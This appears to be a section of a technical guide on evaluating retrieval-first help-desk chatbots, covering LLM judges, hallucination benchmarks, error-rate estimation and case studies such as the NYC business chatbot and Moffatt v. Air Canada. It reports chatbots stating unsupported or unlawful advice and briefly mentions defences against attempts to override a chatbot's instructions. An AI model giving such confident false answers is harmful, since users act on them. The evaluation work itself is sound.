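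In *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026), Xinran Zhang compared judges that split the answer, split the reference, split both, or considered the answer as a whole. In one test, half the answers left out part of the reference's content. GPT-4.1 recognised 16% of these as incomplete when it split the answer and 87% when it split the reference. Splitting the reference used about 28% more text than considering the answer as a whole. Splitting both in one prompt used even more text and caught only 61% of the incomplete answers, so a help desk may do better with separate checks for unsupported claims and omissions.

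Simply asking a judge whether anything is missing works poorly. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested this on notes that software had written about medical consultations. They removed a fact from some notes and added or altered one in others, then had judges score each flawed note and its correct version. Eight kinds of judge gave the flawed note a lower score 79% to 94% of the time if it contained an added or altered fact, but only 50% to 63% of the time if a fact was missing, when guessing would be right 50% of the time. Rewording the instructions and combining several votes did not solve the problem.

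Fox and colleagues got better results by having a model list the facts in the consultation and look for each one in the note. A single prompt that did this flagged 37% of the notes with omissions and raised false alarms on 6% of the complete ones. A version that checked each fact separately flagged 25% of the notes with omissions and raised false alarms on 3% of the complete ones. Both missed most omissions, especially when the note mentioned the missing fact elsewhere.

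*COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026) looks for omissions by replacing a fact in the source with a plausible alternative and measuring how much the summary's probability falls under a language model. If the airline replaced "airport desk" with "call centre" in the entry, the probability of an answer that mentions the desk should fall sharply, while that of the short answer about the fee should hardly change. On 80 pairs of summaries, the method scored between 0.764 and 0.825, where guessing would score 0.5. It needs access to the probability a model assigns to a given text, which many commercial services do not provide.

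However, a complete answer does not always need every fact in the source. If a passenger asks, "Can I pay cash at the desk?", the answer "No, only by card" is enough, though it covers just one of the entry's five facts. Zhang found the same difficulty when testing complete answers written by a language model. The judge that split the reference marked most of them as incomplete.

A curated store makes this easier, because staff can mark which facts an answer to each kind of question must include. For "How do I change tomorrow's flight?", they might require all five. For "How much does it cost?", they might require the fee, the 24-hour condition and the airport desk, since a passenger who knows the price may try to pay it online. The scorer then checks only for the required facts, and if one is missing, the system can send the approved entry instead.

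## Testing the scorer and estimating the system's error rate

Researchers test a scorer by running it on answers that people have already labelled as supported or unsupported. Sensitivity is the share of unsupported answers that the scorer flags. Specificity is the share of supported answers that it passes. Balanced accuracy, the measure used on LLM-AggreFact, is the average of the two.

### Three test sets with human labels

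For *RAGTruth*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) had six language models answer everyday questions, summarise news and describe businesses from supplied text. Annotators then marked every unsupported passage. LLM-AggreFact, introduced in *MiniCheck* with ten sets of labelled claims, has since added RAGTruth as an eleventh. For *FaithBench*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) chose summaries on which popular scorers disagreed, so the test leaves out the easy cases.

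| | RAGTruth | LLM-AggreFact | FaithBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 17,790 answers | 29,320 claims | 660 summaries |
| Labels | Two annotators per answer, and a third if they differed considerably | Taken from nine earlier projects | Two or three annotators per summary, most of them specialists |
| Human agreement | Same verdict on 91.8% of answers | No common figure | Alpha of 0.68 |
| Scorers in 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo caught 97.9% of bad answers, but only 46.9% of its flags were right | GPT-4 had a balanced accuracy of 75.3% | The best had a balanced accuracy of 57.7% |
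| Later scorers | 90.5% balanced accuracy (2026) | 79.5% balanced accuracy (2026) | 84.0% balanced accuracy (2025) |

Alpha measures agreement between annotators, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. In FaithBench's first round, when the annotators worked alone, alpha was sometimes as low as 0. It rose after they discussed their disagreements.

The 2024 scores are now mostly out of date, but scorers have improved more on some tests than on others. On the ten sets that made up LLM-AggreFact in 2024, the current leader among single models, nimble-v4-max, averages 78.4%, only three points above GPT-4. The improvement on FaithBench is much larger, with OpenAI's o3-mini reaching 84.0% in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*. However, o3-mini had examples with the hallucinations marked, which the 2024 scorers did not, and the test had grown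 from 66 articles to 75.

A stronger general model isn't necessarily a better scorer. In *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification*, Do Rosario and Atef (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra and Jev, a decision model that costs 187 times less to run, on 495 claims from LLM-AggreFact. Astra's balanced accuracy was 73.8% and Jev's was 73.3%, a difference too small to be conclusive with so few claims. But Astra accepted 14.1% of the unsupported claims while Jev accepted 23.2%, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. A help desk choosing between them should compare how often each accepts unsupported claims.

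Long sources remain difficult for scorers. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested scorers on naturally occurring errors in RAG answers. None reached 0.7 on F1, which combines sensitivity with the share of flags that are correct. On one test set, scores were 0.09 to 0.23 lower for sources longer than 5,000 characters than for short ones. Most entries in a curated store are far shorter than that, though an airline's fare manual would be an exception.

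### Errors in the labels

Annotators can agree closely and still miss errors, because both may overlook the same one. When other researchers re-annotated 408 RAGTruth answers, the number of marked passages rose from 86 to 865. In *RT4CHART*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) then relabelled 2,675 answers and found hallucinations in about 1.7 times as many as the original labels showed. When a scorer correctly flags an error that the annotators missed, the flag is counted as a false alarm, so the scorer's measured specificity is too low.

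LLM-AggreFact has similar problems. *Verifying the Verifiers* examined 1,749 claims from the benchmark's eleven datasets and three others. The researchers used language models to pick out 344 suspicious cases, which people then reviewed at about four minutes each. They found that 6.7% of the 1,749 claims were mislabeled and 9.1% were ambiguous. In one ambiguous case, the verdict depended on knowing that "Red Devils" is a nickname for Manchester United. After the researchers corrected the labels and removed the ambiguous claims, o1's score rose from 72.7 to 85.4, and a MiniCheck model fell from second place to fifth. The true number of wrong labels may be higher, since the method could not find cases where the models made the same mistake as the annotators.

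Some disagreements come from the labelling rules. RAGTruth would count the true but unsupported statement that the airport desk opens at 4 a.m. as a hallucination, with a note that it may be true. FaithBench would probably label it "benign" and not count it against the answer. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) studied this difference with 900 answers to general-knowledge questions. Annotators judged whether each answer was true, using outside sources if necessary. On 300 of the answers, two people agreed with a kappa of 0.81, another measure on which 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Automatic labels agreed with people much less. For most combinations of judge and answering model, agreement improved when the judge was told to assess truth instead of support.

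A help desk needs the opposite instruction because its answers should stay within the knowledge base entries. The people who label its test answers and the model that scores them must follow the same rule. Otherwise, the team will mistake disagreements caused by different rules for scorer errors.

### Why the flag rate is not the error rate

When unsupported answers are rare, even a good scorer can produce mostly false alarms. *HalluPeer* (2026) reports a test on 1,161 real scientific peer reviews, 20 of which contained hallucinations. A model trained for the task found all 20 but flagged 272 reviews in total, or 23%, when only 1.7% contained hallucinations. Claude Opus 4.7 found 17 of the 20 and wrongly flagged only about 0.3% of the reviews without hallucinations.

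The flag rate f mixes correct flags with false ones. If r is the true share of unsupported answers, then

f = sensitivity × r + (1 − specificity) × (1 − r)

The first part is the unsupported answers that the scorer catches, and the second is the supported answers that it wrongly flags. Solving for r gives

r = (f + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language models used as judges. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the same derivation.

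Suppose the airline's scorer has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, and it flags 100 of 1,000 answers. The estimated true rate of unsupported answers is (0.10 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.05 / 0.75, or 6.7%, which is about 67 answers. The scorer flags about 53 of these and misses 13 or 14. It also wrongly flags 5% of the other 933, or about 47 answers, so nearly half of its flags are false.

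The flag rate also understates improvements. If the airline halved its true error rate to 3.3%, the scorer would still flag 7.5% of answers because the false alarms would remain, so the team would see the flag rate fall by only a quarter.

### When the correction fails

The estimate depends heavily on specificity. The same 100 flags would imply a true rate of 2.8% if the scorer's specificity were really 92%, and 10.3% if it were 98%. A team that measures a specificity of 95% on 200 supported answers cannot rule out either specificity.

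Taking the two rates from a published test is worse, because they change with the material. Hobbs and Hinson report that GauntletScore caught 58% of unsupported claims in one set of news summaries and 93% in a set of Wikipedia claims. It passed 96% of supported claims in one set and 60% in another. If the airline put GauntletScore's average sensitivity of 77% and specificity of 82% into the formula with its own flag rate of 10%, it would get a true rate of about −14%.

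The formula gives a negative result whenever the flag rate is lower than the expected rate of false alarms. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used the correction to estimate how often reviewers of scientific papers made similar points, sets such results to zero. That is reasonable if the result is only slightly negative. But a figure like −14% means the borrowed rates are wrong for this material, and replacing it with zero would hide the problem.

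A weak scorer makes the estimate unstable. With a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.50, the formula's denominator is 0.10, so a change of one percentage point in the flag rate moves the estimate by ten points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns of this instability. It also notes that reusing the scorer's sensitivity and specificity for another answering model assumes the scorer behaves the same way on both models' answers. A new model may make subtler errors, which the scorer catches less often.

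The rates must also describe the same unit as the flags. Suppose a scorer passes 95% of supported claims and fails any answer with a flagged claim. If its mistakes are independent, it will pass only 77% of fully supported answers with five claims each. *Catching One in Five* (2026) had a similar problem with a judge that monitored conversations in a working system. The judge recognised about a fifth of the known kinds of defect, but the formula needs the share of defective replies that it caught. The paper therefore presents its correction only as an illustration, in which one flag per ten replies implied a true rate of 29% to 56%. The judge flagged nothing in one set of conversations, but it misses so much that this result gives almost no information about the true rate.

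A team can avoid most of these problems by checking its own answers. The airline could have a person review all 100 flagged answers and a random 200 of the 900 that passed. Suppose 53 of the flagged answers and three of the 200 passed answers are unsupported. At that rate, 13 or 14 of the 900 would be unsupported, so the total is again about 67 of the 1,000 answers. Allowing for chance in the sample of 200, the true error rate is probably between 5.6% and 9.2%. This takes 300 reviews and does not rely on anyone else's measurements.

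### Building a test set

Support is only part of what the airline needs to know. It also has to test whether the system chooses the right entry and whether it refuses at the right times. A workable order is:

1. Draw several hundred questions at random from the logs, and keep their spelling mistakes and missing details. A team without logs can use questions from e-mails and calls.
2. Add pairs of questions that share most of their words but need different answers, like the two 24-hour rules. Rathore and colleagues made theirs by changing details such as the period or the region.
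3. Add questions that the store does not cover. Some should be close to an existing entry, such as a question about surfboards when the store covers skis.
4. Add conversations with incomplete follow-ups, such as "And for my daughter?", and with changes of topic.
5. Have a person record the correct entry for each question, or "none", before seeing what the system returned. A second person should label some of the questions independently.
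6. Set part of the questions aside, and do not use them to adjust the system.
7. Run the system and record the route, the entry and the full answer for each question.

The fifth step comes before the run because a reviewer who reads a fluent answer first may assume it used the right entry. Some questions will have two acceptable entries, and the label should list both. If the two people often disagree, the entries may be unclear.

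Do Rosario and Atef measured what happens without the sixth step. Their system used the cheap model when its confidence was above a threshold and GPT-6 Astra otherwise. The system's balanced accuracy appeared to be 75.8% when they chose the threshold on the same claims they used for scoring, but it was 74.1% when they scored each claim with a threshold chosen on other claims. The 1.7-point difference came entirely from fitting the threshold to the test claims.

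The random questions and the added ones need separate results because only the random sample gives an estimate of how often passengers get a wrong answer. The near-miss pairs show which mistakes the system makes, but the error rate on them depends on how hard the team made them.

### Reporting each route separately

An average over all answers can hide poor results from one route when another does well. The table shows made-up results for 1,000 random questions to the airline.

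| Route | Questions | Not supported by the text used | Wrong for the passenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry returned word for word | 500 | 0 | 15 |
| Entry rewritten | 200 | 4 | 10 |
| Fallback generation | 100 | 8 | 12 |
| Refusal | 200 | None | None |

Of the 800 answers, 12 are unsupported, so a scorer that made no mistakes would report 98.5% faithfulness. But 37 answers, or 4.6%, are wrong for the passenger who received them. The largest group is the 15 entries returned word for word, which are faithful but either outdated or wrong for the question. A scorer that checks only support cannot detect these errors, so the team must compare the returned entry with the one a person recorded and check that the entry is still true.

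The team can also use the breakdown to decide what to repair. Fallback generation is wrong 12% of the time, compared with 3% for entries returned word for word, so the airline might restrict generation to low-risk subjects. Fixing the 15 errors in the first row requires better matching or more careful upkeep of the store.

### Scoring refusals

The 200 refusals in the table contain no false statements, but some may be failures. If the store had an entry for 40 of those questions, the system missed 40 matches and was right to refuse the other 160. A report should give both numbers, along with the number of questions the system answered when the store had no entry for them.

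Combining everything into one score is harder. Kalai and colleagues point out that a test rewards guessing if it gives no points for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose a second version of the chatbot never refuses and gets 880 of the 1,000 questions right and 120 wrong. Its share of right answers is 88%, compared with 76.3% for the first version, but it misleads more than three times as many passengers.

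Kalai and colleagues propose subtracting points for wrong answers and stating the penalty in the test's instructions. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing and a wrong answer loses t / (1 − t) points, where t is the confidence the model should have before it answers. At t = 0.9 the penalty is nine points, so a model with exactly 90% confidence has an expected score of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0 if it answers, and it gains by answering only if its confidence is higher. With this penalty, the cautious chatbot scores 763 − 37 × 9 = 430 and the one that never refuses scores 880 − 120 × 9 = −200. The cautious version scores higher whenever the penalty is more than about 1.4 points.

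People will disagree about the penalty, so it is best to show errors and unanswered questions side by side at several settings. Rosario and Atef do this for Jev, which can leave a claim undecided when its confidence is low.

| Claims decided | Decided claims passed as supported that really were | Unsupported claims wrongly passed, among those decided |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 84.1% | 23.2% |
| 82.8% | 87.4% | 18.7% |
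| 55.8% | 91.3% | 10.7% |
| 35.2% | 97.1% | 2.1% |

The bottom row has the best figure in the last column, but Jev leaves nearly two thirds of the claims undecided there. A chatbot's report can use the same layout, with the share of questions answered in the first column and the share of wrong answers in the next. The airline can then decide how many passengers' questions it is willing to leave unanswered to avoid one wrong answer.

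### What zero errors can prove

A test without errors does not show that the error rate is zero. If the true rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in n cases is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

p = 3 / n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If the true error rate were higher than 3/n, the chance of seeing no errors in n cases would be less than 5%, so 3/n is called the 95% upper bound. Showing that errors are rarer than 1% takes about 300 cases with no errors, and showing that they are rarer than 0.1% takes about 3,000. One error in 300 cases raises the bound from 1% to about 1.6%.

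Rathore and colleagues' cache made no false matches on 146 questions, so the bound is 3/146, or about 2.1%. But these questions were variations on only 38 originals, so they are not independent. If all the variations on each original succeeded or failed together, the test would contain only 38 independent cases and the bound would be about 8%. The correct bound is probably between these two figures.

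Both figures apply only to deliberately difficult questions like those in the test. To estimate its own error rate, the airline needs a few hundred matches chosen at random from its logs, each from a different passenger.

### Monitoring after launch

The same method works once passengers are using the chatbot. Each week, staff can review a random sample of answers from every route, including answers that the scorer passed and nobody complained about. Forty answers a week from one route add up to more than 500 in a quarter. If none of them is wrong, that is enough to show that the route's error rate is below 1%. If the airline changes the system during the quarter, it has to start counting again.

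New questions show up first in the fallback, so staff should read a sample of what it receives and look for groups of questions on the same subject, such as a strike or a new fare. A sudden rise in refusals may mean that passengers are asking about something new or that an entry has expired.

After adding or changing an entry, the team should rerun the test questions for that entry and its closest neighbours, because the system can return a new entry for questions that another one used to answer. The team should also update the labels, since a new entry may answer a question that was labelled "none".

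The team has to rerun the whole test after any change to the models that compute embeddings, write answers or score them. Providers sometimes change a model without changing its name. Jev's default name can point to a newer version, so Do Rosario and Atef requested a fixed version in every call. Hobbs and Hinson note that providers may retire even fixed versions. If the scorer changes, the team also has to measure sensitivity and specificity again before comparing error rates with earlier months.

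Small changes in the total can be noise. Two runs of Jev on the same 495 claims differed by 0.8 points, though Do Rosario and Atef could not fully document the earlier run. Comparing the old and new versions question by question is more informative. If 12 answers that used to be right are now wrong and 14 that used to be wrong are now right, the total rises by only two, but staff should read all 12 new errors before passengers see the new version.

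## What tests of working systems have found

Few published tests measure the retrieval-first design itself. Kim and colleagues compared HybridRAG with ordinary RAG on the same questions, but nobody checked HybridRAG's answers against their sources. Rathore and colleagues tested PayPal's cache on 200 questions, most of them variations they had written to make it fail. The HIV chatbot in Nigeria had real users, but it could only return stored answers, so its trial did not test a fallback. Most of the other evidence concerns a single step, such as writing an answer from a supplied document, or systems in which a model writes every answer.

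### Answering from a supplied document

FACTS Grounding tests whether a model's answers stay within a document that the test supplies. Because the test involves no search, its results are relevant to a retrieval-first system only when the search has already found the right text. In those cases, they are relevant both to rewriting an entry and to generating an answer from passages.

Google DeepMind (2024) launched the test with 1,719 examples, each containing a document, a request and an instruction to use only the document. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes the current version. The documents come from fields such as finance, medicine and law, and the longest have 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The request writers avoided tasks that needed expert knowledge or mathematics, so the test mostly measures reading and reporting.

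Language models check each response twice. The first check is whether the document supports every claim, and one unsupported claim fails the response. The second is whether the response addresses the request. If a user asks for the main reasons a company's revenue fell and the model replies only that the company faced challenges, the reply is faithful to the document but fails the second check.

The second version kept the requests but replaced the judges and changed their instructions. Cheng and colleagues compared the old and new judges' ratings with human ratings of 320 responses. Their published figures imply that people rated 252 responses as supported and 68 as unsupported, and that the judges did as follows.

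| Judge | Version of the test | Unsupported responses caught, out of 68 | Supported responses wrongly failed, out of 252 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | First | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-4o | First | 20 | 29 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | First | 19 | 54 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Second | 33 | 42 |
| GPT-5 | Second | 46 | 69 |

The first judges missed most of the unsupported responses, so the early scores look too high, including the 83.6% with which an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash led the first leaderboard. The new judges catch more unsupported responses but also raise many more false alarms. People had accepted more than half of the responses that each new judge failed, though some of these may contain errors that people overlooked, as happened with RAGTruth.

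On average, the two new judges passed 78% of the supported responses. If they did the same for every model, a model that never strayed from its document would score about 78%. The best score in December 2025 was 74.2%, and Doroshenko, who writes a newsletter on AI evaluation, gave the leading score in March 2026 as 76.17%, by GPT-5.2. The share of GPT-5.2's answers that contained something unsupported could therefore be much lower than the quarter its score suggests, and the test may have little room left to show improvement among the best models.

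Differences between models are more informative because the same judges scored them all. The next table compares the models' December 2025 scores with their scores on another test in the suite, in which they answer factual questions from memory.

| Model | Answering from a document | Answering from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 76.4% |
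| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1% | 30.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0% | 43.2% |
| o3 | 36.2% | 57.1% |

Gemini 3 Pro scored far higher than its predecessor on recall from memory but somewhat lower on answering from a document. GPT-5.1 scored almost 20 points below GPT-5. A team that moves to a newer model because it seems to know more could therefore get less faithful answers, so it has good reason to rerun its own tests before switching. All six models are at least a year old, and these scores don't show how the strongest models of late 2026 perform.

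The choice of judges may also have affected the ranking. Cheng and colleagues used judges from two companies because models tend to favour their own output. But the second version has no judge from Anthropic, so any remaining favouritism would help Google's and OpenAI's models but not Claude.

Vectara runs a simpler test for its hallucination leaderboard, in which a model summarizes an article it is given. A summary counts as a hallucination if it scores below 0.5 on HHEM, the company's own checker. The articles are not public, which makes it harder for developers to train a model on them. Vectara has since moved to a harder set of articles, so a model's older and newer hallucination rates are not comparable.

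Vectara's hallucination rate measures how often its scorer flags a summary, so the scorer's misses and false alarms affect it. Summarizing articles is also less like a help desk's work than the FACTS Grounding task is. Someone who wants a summary will usually accept any fair selection of the article's contents, but the passenger who flies tomorrow needs one particular rule and its exception. A model could do well on the leaderboard and still leave out the exception.

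### Answering with a search engine

The FACTS suite also tests models that can search the web, which is closer to a fallback that looks beyond the knowledge base. The search test has 1,884 questions, many of which require several searches, such as finding the earliest film written by the creator of *The Sopranos*. Every model uses the same search engine, so differences in scores come from how well each model searches and uses the results.

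| Model | Right | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.8% | 4.4% | 11.8% |
| GPT-5 | 77.7% | 9.1% | 13.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73.2% | 16.9% | 9.9% |

Of the three models, Gemini 3 Pro gave the most correct answers and Claude gave the fewest wrong ones. Under the scoring that Kalai and colleagues propose, Claude would overtake Gemini once the penalty for a wrong answer reached about six points. A penalty that large would be odd in a quiz, but it may be too small for questions about fees or deadlines.

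These questions are harder than most that reach a help desk, so the error rates do not apply there. The test also checks whether each answer matches the known correct one, but not whether the pages the model found support it, so a model that found nothing useful and guessed correctly would get full marks.

### Legal research tools

Legal research is a demanding test of ordinary RAG because vendors own large, well-edited collections and their customers check citations as part of their work. When they added language models, LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked legal citations, and Thomson Reuters claimed its product avoided hallucinations by relying on the trusted content in Westlaw, its legal database.

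*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) tested these companies' tools with just over 200 questions about American law. Some were general research questions, including ones from bar exams. Others depended on a particular court or a recent change in the law, asked for a simple fact about a case, or contained a false premise. The researchers registered their plan before running the test, so they could not choose the most striking measure afterwards.

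The study counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or if it cited a source that did not support its claim. This definition covers both factual accuracy and faithfulness to sources. Even a correct answer counted if the case it cited did not support it, as it should for a lawyer who intends to put the citation in a brief.

Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately and hallucinated on 17%. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research was accurate on 42% and hallucinated on 33%. Ask Practical Law AI, also from Thomson Reuters, hallucinated on 17% but gave incomplete answers or none to more than 60% of the questions. GPT-4 without any legal database hallucinated on 43%. Retrieval from a good collection reduced hallucinations, but the remaining error rates are too high for a help desk that answers questions about fees or deadlines.

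These systems fail in different ways. Lexis+ AI described the "undue burden" test for abortion laws as if it still applied, although the Supreme Court had overruled the case behind it in 2022. The old judgment was a genuine document in a carefully kept collection, so the system needed a record that it had been overruled and a search that used that record. Ask Practical Law AI failed at another step when the researchers asked why Justice Ginsburg had dissented in the decision that legalised same-sex marriage across the United States. She had joined the majority, but the tool did not correct the premise and added further false information.

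Thomson Reuters replied that about 90% of AI-Assisted Research's answers were accurate in its own testing, and that the study's results differed sharply from what customers reported. Part of the gap could come from the study's questions, some of which asked about dissents that never happened, something lawyers rarely do. But the company's test was internal, so outsiders could not check its questions or grading. LexisNexis said it had made a promise about linked citations, not perfect answers. That is a fair reading of the wording, though a citation can link to a real case that does not support the sentence before it.

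Those tests covered tools from 2024. In a report published in October 2025, Vals AI, a company that tests models, compared three newer legal products with ChatGPT and practising lawyers on about 200 research questions. ChatGPT and the legal products were each accurate about 80% of the time, and the lawyers about 71%. The legal products were better than ChatGPT at citing suitable authorities. None of the three came from LexisNexis or Thomson Reuters, and the questions and grading were different, so the results don't show how far the original tools have improved. They do suggest that a specialist collection now adds less to the accuracy of an answer and more to the quality of the evidence behind it.

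### Heart-failure questions without a curated store

In *Comparative quality, readability, and factual reliability of four publicly accessible chatbot systems*, Qin, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested four public chatbots that did not use a curated knowledge base. In August 2025, they asked each chatbot 108 common questions about heart failure, each once and in a new session. Perplexity and Copilot searched the web, as they do by default, while ChatGPT and DeepSeek answered without searching.

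Two reviewers trained in cardiovascular surgery compared all 432 answers with an American clinical guideline and other medical evidence. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained at least one clinically meaningful statement that contradicted the evidence, lacked support, applied advice to too wide a group of patients, or could mislead a patient. They agreed well, with a kappa of 0.84.

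| Chatbot | Web search | Answers with hallucinations, out of 108 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | No | 6 (5.6%) | 2.6% to 11.6% |
| ChatGPT | No | 8 (7.4%) | 3.8% to 13.9% |
| Copilot | Yes | 10 (9.3%) | 5.1% to 16.2% |
| Perplexity | Yes | 16 (14.8%) | 9.3% to 22.7% |

In total, 40 answers (9.3%) contained a hallucination. The reviewers rated none of the hallucinations as highly severe, defined as likely to encourage unsafe action or delay emergency care. They rated some as moderate, a category that includes statements that could affect how a patient takes medication.

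The two chatbots that searched the web produced 26 of the 40. This test can't show whether searching was the cause, because each chatbot ran on a different model and only Perplexity differed clearly from any of the others. The cancer-information study gives some reason to suspect the search, since chatbots limited to a reviewed website did far better there than those using Google. But nobody compared Perplexity's answers with the pages it had found, so its errors could have come from poor pages, from misreading good ones, or from the model's training.

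Qin and colleagues measured factual accuracy against medical evidence, not faithfulness to a source, so their 9.3% cannot be compared directly with a FACTS Grounding score. It is closer to the share of answers that are wrong for the person who asked, which is the last column of a help desk's report by route.

The questions were a fixed list of things patients commonly ask, which suits a curated store because a cardiologist could check the 108 answers once and a system could then return them unchanged. The reviewers would presumably have caught most of the 40 errors during that check, since they caught them in the study. The study does not show how often real patients, with their own wording and circumstances, would have been given the wrong one of the 108 answers.

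### Woebot's library and its guardrails

The trial of Woebot, a mental health chatbot, comes closest to testing a retrieval-first system with users. According to Olisaeloka and colleagues, Woebot's generative version uses a language model only to fill gaps in its curated library. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention* (Campellone, Flom and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial, in which 160 American adults were randomly assigned to use either the generative version or a rule-based one for two weeks.

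The chatbot had several safeguards. If a classifier found signs that a user might harm themselves or somebody else, the chatbot kept the message from the model and offered the user a list of helplines. A second classifier detected off-topic messages, including attempts to override the chatbot's instructions. The model was instructed not to diagnose or give medical advice. Its output then went through a content filter and checks for banned words and the required format.

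After the trial, two members of the study team coded each of the 2,207 replies that the model had generated, and the lead investigator settled disagreements. Every reply passed, meaning that it gave no advice or diagnosis, used no offensive language and did not answer an off-topic question.

By the 3/n rule, this would put the true failure rate below about 0.14% if the replies were independent. They were not, because they went to only 81 people. If all the replies to one person passed or failed together, the bound would be 3/81, or 3.7%. The right figure lies somewhere between. Reviewers disliked four replies, and three of those came from one user's session, which suggests that clustering matters. In those three, the chatbot had switched to Spanish after a message in Spanish. In the fourth, a user mentioned only being hungover, and the chatbot answered that this can mean having a good time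 and making memories.

None of the four broke a rule, but nobody compared the replies with the library, so a reply that misreported an approved text could have passed. Campellone and colleagues write that no safety-related hallucination occurred, which is true only by their own criteria. The result supports the claim that layered checks kept the model away from diagnoses and medical advice for two weeks, but it does not give an error rate for facts.

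The conversations also left little room for factual errors, because participants mostly described a mood or a problem, worked through negative thoughts, or listed things they were grateful for. Generation helped most clearly with understanding users' problems. Users confirmed that the generative version had understood their problem in 286 of 292 cases (98%), compared with 178 of 258 (69%) for the rule-based one. Average satisfaction was about the same in both groups. For a help desk, the higher confirmation rate supports letting a model interpret what the user wants, which does not require letting it write the answer.

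The trial report doesn't break down the replies by route, so it is unknown how often the library supplied the answer. Olisaeloka and colleagues say that the chatbot was built on a model called Ada-002, but according to Campellone and colleagues, that model only sorted messages into on-topic and off-topic, while text-davinci-003 wrote most of the replies. Both models are long out of date, since the trial began in October 2023. All the trial's authors worked for Woebot Health, and members of the study team coded the replies, so an independent review would be more convincing.

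There is even less evidence about other mental health chatbots. Olisaeloka and colleagues reviewed 21 studies from 11 countries and found none that used a standard measure of hallucination. Only two, the Woebot trial and a trial of Therabot, reported formal monitoring for harmful events. Therabot is a model trained further on therapy conversations that experts wrote or selected. In its trial, clinicians supervised every reply and had to step in 13 times to correct problems such as inappropriate medical advice.

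The count of 13 failures to none in the two trials doesn't show that a library works better than further training, because the chatbots did different things and the review gives no total for Therabot's replies. Close supervision found the 13 cases. In most of the other studies nobody watched the conversations, so the absence of reported harm there is little evidence of safety. Nobody measured how often Ana's answers were right.

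### Government chatbots

Public services seem well suited to this kind of system because the government writes and publishes the rules. Britain's Government Digital Service built GOV.UK Chat, an ordinary RAG system, to answer questions from GOV.UK, the main government website.

In January 2024 the service published the findings of its first pilot. Nearly 70% of users found the answers useful and just under 65% were satisfied, but the team concluded that the answers were not accurate enough for a site like GOV.UK. It found a few hallucinations, mostly in response to ambiguous or inappropriate questions. With the ambiguous questions, the failure began before the system generated any text, and a clarifying question might have prevented it.

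In the pilot, some users also dismissed the risk of errors because they trusted the GOV.UK name. Similarly, the more people trust the organisation that approved the entries in a curated store, the less likely they may be to question a generated answer shown beside those entries, even if it is labelled as generated.

New York City launched a chatbot for business owners in October 2023 and said that it drew on more than 2,000 official web pages. In March 2024 The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology, reported that the chatbot was telling businesses they could break the law. The chatbot wrongly said that employers could take a share of their workers' tips, that shops could refuse cash, and that landlords did not have to accept tenants who pay with housing vouchers.

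The reporters tested the chatbot from outside, so they could not see which pages it had retrieved. The search may have missed the relevant rule, or the model may have ignored it and answered from its training data. That data covers the law of other places much more fully, and many American cities let shops refuse cash. The two faults need different fixes, and a record of the passages retrieved for each answer would have quickly shown which one occurred.

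The Markup chose its questions for their importance, not at random, so its findings cannot be used to estimate an error rate. They do show that official sources are not enough to ensure correct answers. Questions about tips, cash and vouchers are easy to foresee, and a city lawyer could approve an answer of a few sentences to each. A retrieval-first system with those answers in its knowledge base would still have had to match each question to the right entry, but it would not have depended on a model to state the law.

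### The Air Canada ruling

*Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided in 2024 by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, arose from one wrong chatbot answer. In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. It told him that he could buy a ticket at once and apply for the lower fare within 90 days. He did so, but the airline refused him the lower fare because its policy did not allow applications after travel.

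The chatbot's reply contradicted this policy, even though it included a link to the page that stated it. Comparing the reply with the linked page would have exposed the error.

It is less clear which step failed, because Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked. The chatbot may not have used a language model. If it returned scripted text, somebody had either written a wrong entry in the knowledge base or left an old one in place after the policy changed. If a model composed the reply, the error came from either the search or the generation.

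Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule by following the link. It also suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected both arguments. It saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a company's website against another, and it found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It awarded Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

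Although the decision came from a small-claims tribunal and does not bind other courts, its reasoning is relevant to how a team treats citations. A link lets a careful user find a mistake, but in this case it did not excuse the company for making one.
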